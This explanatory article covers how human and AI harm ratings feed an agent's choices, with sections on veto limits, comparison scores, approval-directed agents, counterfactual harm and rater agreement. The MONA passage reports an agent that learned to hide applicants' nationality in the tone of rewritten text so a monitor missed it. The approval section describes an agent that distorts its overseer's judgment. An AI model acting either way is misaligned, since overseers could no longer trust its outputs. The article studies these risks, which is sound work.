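# Human and AI ratings of harm and outcomes as inputs to an agent's choices: how reliable they are and how they can be manipulated

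## How ratings enter an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. It usually has several possible actions at each step, and to choose among them it needs some measure of how harmful each action is and how good its results would be. In chess, the rules define winning, which provides this measure. Office work, medical advice and most other open-ended tasks have no such definition of success, and a formula written by a programmer can easily reward the wrong thing in a case the programmer did not foresee.

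One alternative is to ask for judgments. A rater, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, gives a proposed action a harm rating, which can be a number, a category or a yes/no vote. Raters can also give a possible result of the action an outcome value, a number for how desirable that result is. A fixed rule then turns these judgments into a choice.

### The basic rule and a worked case

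Most versions of the rule start from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should guide choice. Its orthodox principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A limit on harm goes on top. Write P(o|a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o, V(o) for the outcome value, H(a) for the harm rating and h for the highest harm rating that the agent's operators accept. The rule is then:

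choose the action a with the largest Σ P(o|a)V(o), among actions with H(a) ≤ h.

Suppose a server is nearly full and someone tells an agent to free disk space before an overnight job. The agent can delete old backups, compress the logs or ask the user what to do. The numbers below are invented and use scales from 0 to 100.

| Action | Outcomes (probability, value) | Expected value | Harm rating |
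|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | nobody ever needs them (0.9, 100); someone needs them (0.1, 0) | 90 | 40 |
| Compress logs | enough space (0.8, 80); the job fails (0.2, 30) | 70 | 20 |
| Ask the user | a prompt answer (0.6, 80); the disk fills during the wait (0.4, 20) | 56 | 2 |

With the limit h at 30, the agent rules out deletion and compresses the logs. If the harm rating for deletion is 15 points too low, at 25, deletion passes the limit. It has the highest expected value, so the agent erases the backups, with a one in ten chance that somebody will need them. Overrating harm by the same amount does less damage. If the raters put compression 15 points too high, at 35, the agent asks the user instead and gives up 14 points of expected value. Overrating the harm of asking by 15 points does not change the agent's choice.

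The agent multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, which shrinks any error in the value. If deletion has a 10% chance of losing the backups, a 15-point error in how bad that loss is changes the expected value of deletion by only 1.5 points. Harm ratings are not weighted this way, so a small error can change the decision when the rating is near the limit, while even a large one may not matter when the rating is far from it.

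The limit can also keep the agent from choosing deletion, which the outcome values in this case cannot do. Compression would match deletion in expected value only if raters scored the lost backups at −200, and the form accepts only scores from 0 to 100.

A rating of 25 can be wrong for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Reliability is the extent to which ratings repeat across raters or days, and a careless rater who types 25 reduces it. Validity is the extent to which ratings measure the harm they are meant to measure. A whole panel might agree on 25 because everyone thought only about tonight, and checking the panel's agreement would not expose that mistake. Manipulability is the extent to which somebody with a stake in the choice, or the agent itself, can change the ratings. For example, a colleague who wants the space might argue the raters down to 25.

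The time horizon is one source of such mistakes. *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three meanings of "harmful". An action may lead to an unsafe outcome immediately, before the agent next has a real choice, or eventually, whatever the agent does afterwards. In the paper's example, a car stops suddenly on a highway and avoids an obstacle, but seconds later the cars behind hit it no matter what it does next. An agent that can predict the pile-up can use ratings based on any of the three meanings, but one that cannot will brake if the raters considered only immediate harm. In the paper's game-based experiments, participants tended to consider long-term harm, even when the situation was uncertain and the harm would fall on others. This is encouraging, though a game is very different from a real setting such as a server room.

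### Veto, score and training data

The harm limit in the disk example is a veto. The agent may favour an action for any reason, and the rating can only rule it out. Mandel and colleagues use crowd workers this way. The crowd marks each pairing of situation and action as harmful or not harmful, and the agent takes only actions marked not harmful. The researchers judge the result mainly by the share of passed actions that are safe, since they would much rather block many safe actions than let one harmful action through. A crowd could get a perfect score by passing almost nothing, so they also count how many cases it passes.

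Ratings can instead serve as a score that determines which of the permitted actions the agent takes, as the outcome values do in the basic rule. They can also serve as training data. Developers collect ratings in advance and adjust the agent to earn high ones, often through a reward model, which learns from the ratings to score new behaviour. No rater then needs to review what the agent does when it is in use.

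Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, compared several of these arrangements in 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. These games make a fair test because their scoring often ignores morality or even rewards immoral actions. Along expert routes, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. Annotators went through the source code and marked immoral actions with a severity from 1 to 3. The agent learned to estimate how many points each action would bring in the long run. For the veto, the researchers had a language model rate each action for immorality and subtracted 10 from the estimate of any action rated above a threshold, which in practice banned it.

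Without a veto, the agent's immoral actions came to an average severity of 3.13 per episode. A veto based on a language model's ratings lowered this to 1.90, and one based on the games' own annotations lowered it to 0.13. Progress through the games hardly changed (3.68%, 3.64% and 3.52%). Nearly all the harm that remained under the first veto therefore came from errors by the rater, a 2019 model that scored only 63.4% on a hard test of everyday moral judgment. The veto's small effect on progress should be read with more caution, because even without it these agents earned on average less than 4% of the points still available, and so had little progress to lose. Expert routes that finish the games avoid needless wrongdoing, but their immoral actions still add up to a severity of 14.12, which suggests that a strict veto would make some of the games impossible to complete.

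The same ratings worked less well in other roles. When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted the language model's raw score from the agent's estimates, with no threshold, severity rose to 2.42 and progress fell to 3.08%, because the threshold had been filtering out noise. When they used the ratings for training, by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, severity was 2.15 with the language model and 1.26 with the perfect annotations. The comparison with their veto was not quite even, since the veto used a penalty of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that training has an advantage, because a penalty on the reward can take account of what an action led to, whereas their veto depended only on a short description of the action.

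### Rankings, distances and fixed points

If each action leads to one certain outcome, a ranking of outcomes is enough, and the agent takes the action whose outcome ranks highest. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking may not be enough, because the choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the agent must choose between a middling outcome for sure and a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes. If the best is rated 100, the middling 60 and the worst 0, the coin toss is worth 50 on average, so the sure outcome is better. If the middling outcome is rated 40 instead, the coin toss is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a rater who gives only a ranking has not given the agent enough information to choose.

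The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to measure the distances between ranked outcomes, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They compare a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until they like both options equally. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On this account, a rater who gives the middle outcome 60 out of 100 would swap it for a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

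Such a scale still has no natural zero or unit, much like a temperature scale. Multiplying every outcome value by 4 and adding 1 leaves every comparison of expected values unchanged, but it can change whether a fixed limit vetoes an action. If one rater gives an action 20 and another, using the rescaled numbers, gives it 81, a limit of 30 allows the action under the first rating and blocks it under the second, even though the raters may agree about everything.

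A veto therefore needs a fixed point that raters share. Worked examples can provide one. The annotators of the text adventures compared each scene with reference cases, in which murder had severity 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. Probability can also provide one, since 0 and 1 mean the same to everybody. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and propose to reject any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. They picture a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If five members put the risk at 1% and the sixth at 60%, the average is about 11%, and the action may well be allowed. Only the highest estimate is certain not to understate the danger. Since real theories are not equally credible, Bengio and colleagues'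 method also weighs each one by how well it fits the data.

A veto is also hard to reconcile with continuity, an axiom of standard expected value theory under which no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble involving it, however small the chance. Many people say that they would never risk their life for $10. The encyclopedia's counterexample is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. If raters marked an action as over the limit whenever it could conceivably kill someone, an agent could not even cross a street, so a usable harm rating must reflect likelihood as well as severity.

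Training also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, because it trades improvement in one situation against decline in another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that relies only on comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, model A avoids a critical medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100, while model B does slightly better on two others, improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins puts B ahead by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns "A is better than B" answers into numerical scores, does not solve this problem, because a response that fixes a spelling mistake can win as reliably as one that fixes dangerous advice.

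Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, instead of just which answer was better, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Raters reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is good evidence that comparisons lose information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. It is weaker evidence that stated payments capture that strength, because the models were also tested on stated payments and no one actually paid.

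### Approval-directed agents

Rating outcomes can be hard for people because they may have to judge states of the world far in the future. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that relies on ratings of actions instead. This approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought it over at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A single rating covers both harm and benefit, so in the disk example the overseer would weigh the lost backups against the free space and rate deletion below compression.

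In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano returned to the idea and gave several reasons for it. The overseer needs to know only what the agent knows to evaluate an action, whereas a person might have to become far wiser than anyone is now to evaluate a whole future. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, for example, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence. Developers also avoid committing the agent to a theory of rational choice that may prove mistaken, because the overseer can give a low rating to any action that follows from the mistake. The agent should also accept correction, because it shuts down if the overseer would rate that above carrying on, even when it calculates that it could do more good by staying on.

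The differences between the overseer's ratings still have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Christiano gives the example of an agent that sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives. If the overseer instead rated an unnecessary detour at 0.995, because it is barely worse than the direct road, the agent would take the detour.

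The main objection is that an agent that searches hard enough for actions its overseer would approve may find some that earn approval by distorting the overseer's judgment, so that merely looking at the proposal does the damage. Arbital concedes this for versions in which the agent learns from real people's ratings, and reports that some researchers regard the problem as fatal. Christiano partly answers the objection by arguing that the incentive to distort judgment operates only when a person sees the action, not when the agent carries it out.

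Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) credits an action with the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and benefit from it in the next. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus the overseer's prediction of how useful it will be. In one experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications, where a monitor missed it, but the MONA agent did not learn to do this with the same monitor and rewards.

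The protection depended on where the forecast came from. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater's opinion with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, the hidden signals returned. Approval has to rest on whether an action looks good in advance, so the agent still has a reason to make a single action look better than it is, and MONA does not remove that reason. Judging actions in advance also rules out some excellent ones. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, played a 37th move in their second game that baffled top players until the game was over, and an overseer rating moves in advance would probably have marked it down.

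## What raters are asked, and how answers become numbers

Vetoes, scores and reward models all require raters' opinions in a form a program can use, and every form of question loses part of the opinion. Suppose a rater thinks deleting the old backups is risky but probably fine. Depending on the question, the rater may answer 40 out of 100, answer "moderate", vote to allow the deletion, or call it "worse than compressing the logs". An agent can check the 40 against a limit of 30, but not the comparison with compressing the logs.

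### Forms of question

A scale from 0 to 100 gets the most information from each answer, because ten answers are enough to give both the order of ten actions and the distances between them. PluriHarms, a collection of people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, uses such a scale. But one rater's 40 can express the same opinion as another's 60, and anchor examples reduce this difference but don't remove it. If the instructions put the loss of an hour's work at 20 and the loss of a year's work at 70, raters share those two points, but each still has to judge where the lost backups fall between them.

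A short severity scale is less detailed but has clearer definitions. Translators who check machine translations, for example, call an error "major" if it significantly alters the meaning and "minor" if it is noticeable but leaves the meaning largely intact. Raters can check a case against those definitions, but they have no definition of how a 61 differs from a 64. The drawback of a short scale is that it treats all cases within one step as equal, and the size of the steps is unknown. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5. Adding up severities ignores this, so on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues used for the text adventures, three attempted thefts weigh as much as one murder.

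A yes/no vote records only which side of a line a rater puts an action on. That is enough for a veto, but each rater decides privately where the line is. The share of "harmful" votes can mislead, because it measures how many raters put the action over the line, not how far over it is. For example, nine raters in ten might vote against both a rude email and a lethal instruction. Speech research also supports using a finer scale. *Same Words, Different Judgments*, a 2026 comparison of text and audio ratings, recommends continuous ratings for audio because they preserve the strength of a preference. Raters tend to favour the clip they heard last, and researchers cannot correct yes/no answers for this afterwards.

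Raters choosing between two items need no common scale, because "A is worse than B" means the same from a strict rater as from a lenient one. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten actions to 4,950 for a hundred. Some answers can be inferred from others. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, they probably prefer A to D. Many pairs are also a waste of time. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) explain in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that comparing the two worst candidates reveals almost nothing about which candidates are the best. They therefore recommend starting with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the contenders, then using comparisons to separate them. So far, their method has beaten the few existing alternatives only in simulations, not with real raters.

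Ranking a whole list implies a choice between every pair of items, but long lists are hard to rank. Best–worst scaling, a technique from market research, shows people a few items at a time and asks only for the best and the worst. With four items, those two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), a project on generating memes, used a version of this method and cites a guideline for how many such questions a person should answer. For 40 items in sets of four, the guideline gives 30 to 50 questions, while comparing every pair would take 780. Like any ranking, the result doesn't show how far apart the items are or at what point they become unacceptable.

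### From choices to scores

Comparisons can still produce numbers if many people answer, or if one person answers many times, because close calls split the answers and clear ones do not. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a formula. Give each item a positive strength w, and suppose that the chance of A winning against B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B).

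Now let the score s be the natural logarithm of w, and divide top and bottom by w_A. The formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The odds of A winning are therefore exp(s_A − s_B), so the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If 75% pick A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. At 90% the gap is ln 9, about 2.20, and at 99% it is about 4.60.

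Suppose 90% of raters say that deleting the backups on the full server is more harmful than compressing the logs, and 75% say that compressing the logs is more harmful than asking the user. If asking has a score of 0, compression has 1.10 and deletion has 3.30. Raters have not yet compared deletion with asking, but the model predicts odds of 9 × 3, or 27 to 1, that a rater will call deletion more harmful, which is a probability of about 96%. If the actual figure were 80%, no set of three scores would fit all the answers, and the raters would probably be weighing more than one kind of harm.

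Real answers rarely fit any set of scores perfectly, so researchers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A reward model works the same way, except that a neural network computes each score from the text, and training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets compare any two responses only once, so developers never observe how often raters prefer one to the other, and a rate such as 75% is what would determine the gap between their scores.

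Like outcome values, these scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to all three in the server example changes no prediction. Raters who compared three trivial actions could produce the same percentages as raters who compared three catastrophic ones. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone at what point an action becomes too harmful.

Statisticians usually settle the matter by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores add up to zero, which is enough to rank actions but would be risky for vetoing them. Under that convention, deletion scores 1.83. If a fourth action is added, wiping the whole server, and 99% of raters call it more harmful than deletion, deletion's score drops to 0.22, although nobody has changed their mind about deletion. A veto limit set at 1 would then let deletion through. *The Hitchhiker's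 Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, warns that a single Bradley–Terry score does not give the probability that a response is correct. Safety checks that block some responses need a further calibration step to turn scores into probabilities.

Comparisons have to be supplemented with some absolute information. Goldberger and Rudi observe that ratings, unlike comparisons, reveal the average level of a group of items. The average doesn't help with their own task of picking the best few items, and they describe how an early version of their method wrongly favoured ratings for supplying it. An agent with a harm limit does need this information, because it has to know whether the whole group is acceptable.

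One way to add this information is to let raters reject every response. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters could name a winner or answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an outside option to the reward model, which a rater can choose instead of any response. A response's score is then the logarithm of the odds that raters choose it over the outside option. If three quarters would choose the response, its score is 1.10, and if one quarter would, its score is −1.10. A score below zero means "unacceptable", but that threshold depends on how raters view the outside option, since those who dread having no answer will accept worse responses.

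Another way is to collect ratings alongside comparisons and use the most dependable ratings as anchors. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each category of painting. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared paintings in pairs. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings mainly by the comparisons, then set the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. With these anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 points without them.

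### When the form changes the answer

All this assumes that a rater has one opinion and that different questions recover more or less of it. Psychologists have doubted that since at least 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals. Offered a choice between a good chance of a small win and a small chance of a large one, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a critique of training on human feedback, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite preference reversals among the results suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If so, there may be no true harm rating for a better form to uncover.

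An early test on AI outputs seemed to show that reversals were common. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and, independently, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" allowed. The human choice matched the one implied by the human scores in only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which is to be expected because a seven-point scale rounds away small differences. The two methods named different winners in 14.2% of the pairs, which is still about a third of those in which both named a winner. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side said "equal", agreement was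 62.7%. The same half credit would raise the match between scores and choices to about 63%. Much of the mismatch could therefore be ordinary disagreement and noise, and the form of the question may explain little of it.

They also found that the form of the question can change how two reward models compare, and this result is harder to dismiss. They trained one reward model on an AI rater's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. People judged the picks against answers from a stronger model. When the judges chose between answers, picking with the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over an unselected response, compared with 5.3 for the score-trained one. When the judges gave scores, the two were practically tied, with gains of 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the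 score-trained one.

More recent experiments keep the raters and items the same and change only the question. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which would make any ranking more stable. But the researchers report that agreement was still higher for comparisons when they equalised the number of judgments.

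The effect was smaller in translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators assess the same machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 for single translations, 0.36 for side-by-side marking and 0.24 for the simple choice. For Chinese to English, all three figures were between 0.22 and 0.25. Simply choosing the better translation therefore barely improved agreement, and the largest gain came from marking errors side by side.

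The translators also marked errors more consistently across two translations when they saw them together. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% of the time if they saw them together. The three methods still produced stable rankings of the translation systems, because errors in single judgments average out over many sentences. A veto depends on the rating of the one action the agent is about to take, so errors can't average out across cases. The form of the question also affects AI raters' answers.

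### Harm compared with what?

Even with a perfectly clear scale, raters still need to know what to compare an action with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The milder treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom (20% of all patients) die of the disease. The harsher treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a rater who sees only the results has no reason to prefer one. Doctors favour the milder treatment because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without it.

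To capture this, Richens and colleagues start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had it not happened. They replace "had it not happened" with a default action, such as giving no treatment. For a given outcome, the harm of an action is then

the average of max(0, U_default − U_actual),

where U_actual is how well off the person is and U_default is how well off they would have been under the default. The average runs over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

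If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the milder treatment has an expected harm of 0. The harsher one kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit, which is the share of patients saved who would otherwise have died, is 0.3 for the milder treatment and 0.4 for the harsher one. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so expected value alone gives no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues subtract the harm again, multiplied by a number for how averse to harm the agent should be. Any positive number makes the milder treatment score higher.

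Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market and an AI assistant managing it. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which also multiplies any loss. One that penalises variation in the return never makes the $10 trade, and may cancel the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm measures losses against what Alice would have had if it had left her money alone, so it has no reason to pass up the extra $10.

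The most serious objection concerns the default, because changing it can reverse the judgment about which treatment is harmful. Suppose the harsher treatment is the hospital's standard. A doctor who gives the milder one now counts as harming every patient who dies but would have been cured by the harsher one. If the two treatments succeed or fail independently, that is 20% × 80%, or 16% of patients, although the same treatment harmed nobody when the default was no treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to fit the purpose, such as a placebo to measure a medicine's harm or standard care to judge negligence. That is sensible, but an agent's operator could pick a default that makes the agent look harmless.

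Other cases are a problem for the underlying account whatever the default. If an agent deletes a file that a scheduled clean-up would have deleted a minute later, the owner is no worse off than they would have been without the agent, so under the simple definition the agent has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that such puzzles also arise in the study of causation, and that a more detailed causal analysis, which follows the path from action to outcome, can resolve them.

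Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, and a trial of the two treatments would record 20% deaths in each group. Working out the harm therefore requires a theory of how the treatments act, though Richens and colleagues show that an upper bound on the harm can be found without a complete theory. A rater who marks an action as harmful is relying on such a theory, and two raters with the same values can disagree because they imagine different outcomes if the agent does nothing. Stating the default in the question removes one source of disagreement.

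### One act or a policy

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a problem about the scope of the question. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The gamble saves more people on average, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. She adds that the gamble would still save more people on average if the chance of saving three were only 34%, and that choosing the certain rescue would then be even harder to criticise.

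Suppose a designer must decide a hundred such emergencies at once, each independent of the others. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the safe option now looks unreasonable, even though each emergency is the same as before.

Her driving example works the same way with smaller risks. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill 300 people on average, while changing lanes would kill 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

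Ratings of single acts can therefore add up to a policy that the same raters would reject. Thoma applies this to the Moral Machine, a website that gathered judgments from around the world on how a self-driving car should behave in a crash. Its dilemmas involved one car and no uncertainty. She expects that if researchers instead asked the public about single risky cases, the answers would often be risk-averse, and a fleet of cars that followed them would almost certainly kill more people.

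Asking about the policy also has drawbacks. Users would own cars that make choices they find reckless, and might feel responsible for deaths they had no way to prevent. Companies and regulators would control decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma finds neither answer obviously right and thinks the choice may depend on the setting, but she argues that a designer cannot satisfy both kinds of judgment.

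Her figures hold only if the cases are independent. Copies of one agent share flaws, so if a whole fleet misjudges the speed of approaching cars in fog, the bad outcomes happen together and do not average out. Raters judging a policy would need to know how likely such a shared failure is.

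## How far human raters agree about harm

Suppose two people review the same 100 actions proposed by an agent and mark each one as harmful or acceptable. When they disagree about an action, whether the agent takes it depends on which person it asks. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same rating. The same raters can appear to agree closely on one common measure and poorly on another.

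### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that both raters rate the same way. Suppose two raters judge 100 actions. Each flags 10 as harmful, and 5 of the flagged actions are the same for both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their percentage agreement is 90%.

That sounds high, but two raters who each flagged 10% of actions at random would also agree most of the time. They would both flag an action 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

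κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is 1 when raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If each rater had flagged 50 actions and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Weighted kappa, used for scales with several steps, counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

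Percentage agreement is most misleading when harm is rare. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 actions as harmful, and both flag 5 of the same ones, they agree on 90% of the actions but disagree about 10 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. An agent that consults only the first rater will carry out five actions that the second would have blocked. If the second rater never flagged anything, the two would still agree on 90% of the actions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would fall from 0.44 to 0.

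Krippendorff's alpha, which the translation study used, works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The expected disagreement is what would result from shuffling all the ratings at random among the items. For the two raters above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. On a numerical scale, researchers often square the gap between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

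Alpha therefore depends on the items as well as the raters. Suppose two raters give the same score half the time and differ by one step the other half, which makes the observed disagreement 0.5. If their scores are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the expected disagreement is 4 and alpha is 0.88. If half their scores are 1 and half are 2, the expected disagreement is 0.5 and alpha is 0. The raters disagree by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the best and worst items are only one step apart, so a one-step disagreement hides whether an item is among the best or the worst.

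### The same raters, four different results

Two studies from Appen, a company that supplies human ratings, measured how far raters agree about harm. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 trained raters judge 2,904 responses from four AI models to prompts that invited bad behaviour. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). Overall alpha was about 0.80, which is high for this kind of judgment. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) later broke the agreement down by model. They also reported Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure designed for lopsided ratings, and the share of ratings that marked a response as a plain refusal, such as "I can't help with that".

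| Model rated | Refusals | "Not at all harmful", including refusals | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 37.6% | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 89.3% | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 |

Although the raters, prompts and scale stayed the same, alpha ranged from 0.280 to 0.936. The raters agreed more about Claude's responses than about Pixtral's by exact agreement and AC2, but far less by alpha. Nearly nine in ten ratings of Claude's responses were "not at all harmful", and alpha can be low when ratings vary so little, even if raters mostly agree. Ford and colleagues found that most disagreements about Claude's responses were one step apart on the scale.

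AC2's estimate of chance agreement stays low when one answer dominates. This avoids the low score for Claude, but it also makes AC2 a poor guide for a veto. In the yes/no example, the equivalent figure is 0.88 for the two raters who share five flags and 0.89 when the second rater never flags anything. AC2 can therefore be high even when one rater cannot recognise harm at all, so an operator who depends on raters to catch rare harms learns more from kappa or alpha.

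Refusals help to explain the high figures, because a plain refusal is easy to recognise and raters have nothing to disagree about. GPT-4o refused most often and had the highest alpha. Among the four newer models in the follow-up, Qwen Omni refused about 40% of the time and had an alpha of 0.912, while the other three refused less than 2% of the time and had alphas between 0.276 and 0.620. Van Doren and Ford had suggested that Claude's frequent refusals probably caused the lower agreement about its responses. The later figures do not support this, because GPT-4o refused almost five times as often as Claude and still had the highest alpha.

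### A hundred people, 150 prompts

High agreement among raters may only mean that most items were easy to judge. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to collect prompts that divide raters. Earlier collections included ratings from people of varied backgrounds, but their prompts weren't chosen specifically for this.

The researchers started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from completely benign to unmistakably harmful. In one example used to guide the model, the benign version asks how a pin tumbler lock works, the middle one asks how to open a basic lock with household items, and the harmful one asks for a quick, quiet method that leaves no trace. From more than 62,000 such prompts, an algorithm picked 150 that covered many kinds of harm. It was designed to favour the middle of the range, with 64% of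 prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1% at each extreme.

A hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about today's weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children across borders as an example of 100. Participants rated everything else according to their own values. The order of the prompts by average rating broadly followed their intended levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean an identical order).

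Ratings varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided people asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents, a question that either a nurse or someone in danger could ask. Part of this pattern would appear on any scale with two ends, since ratings that average 95 have little room to spread upwards. Still, raters agree least about the borderline cases in which a harm limit is most likely to affect the decision.

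Li and colleagues then examined what the ratings depended on. Features of the prompt, such as the kind of action, its likely effects and the values at stake, accounted for 27.3% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.273). Rater traits, which included age, education, politics, empathy and moral outlook, accounted for only 2.3%. This rose to 6.9% when the statistical model allowed traits to interact, so that politics, for example, could matter more for people who had encountered abuse online.

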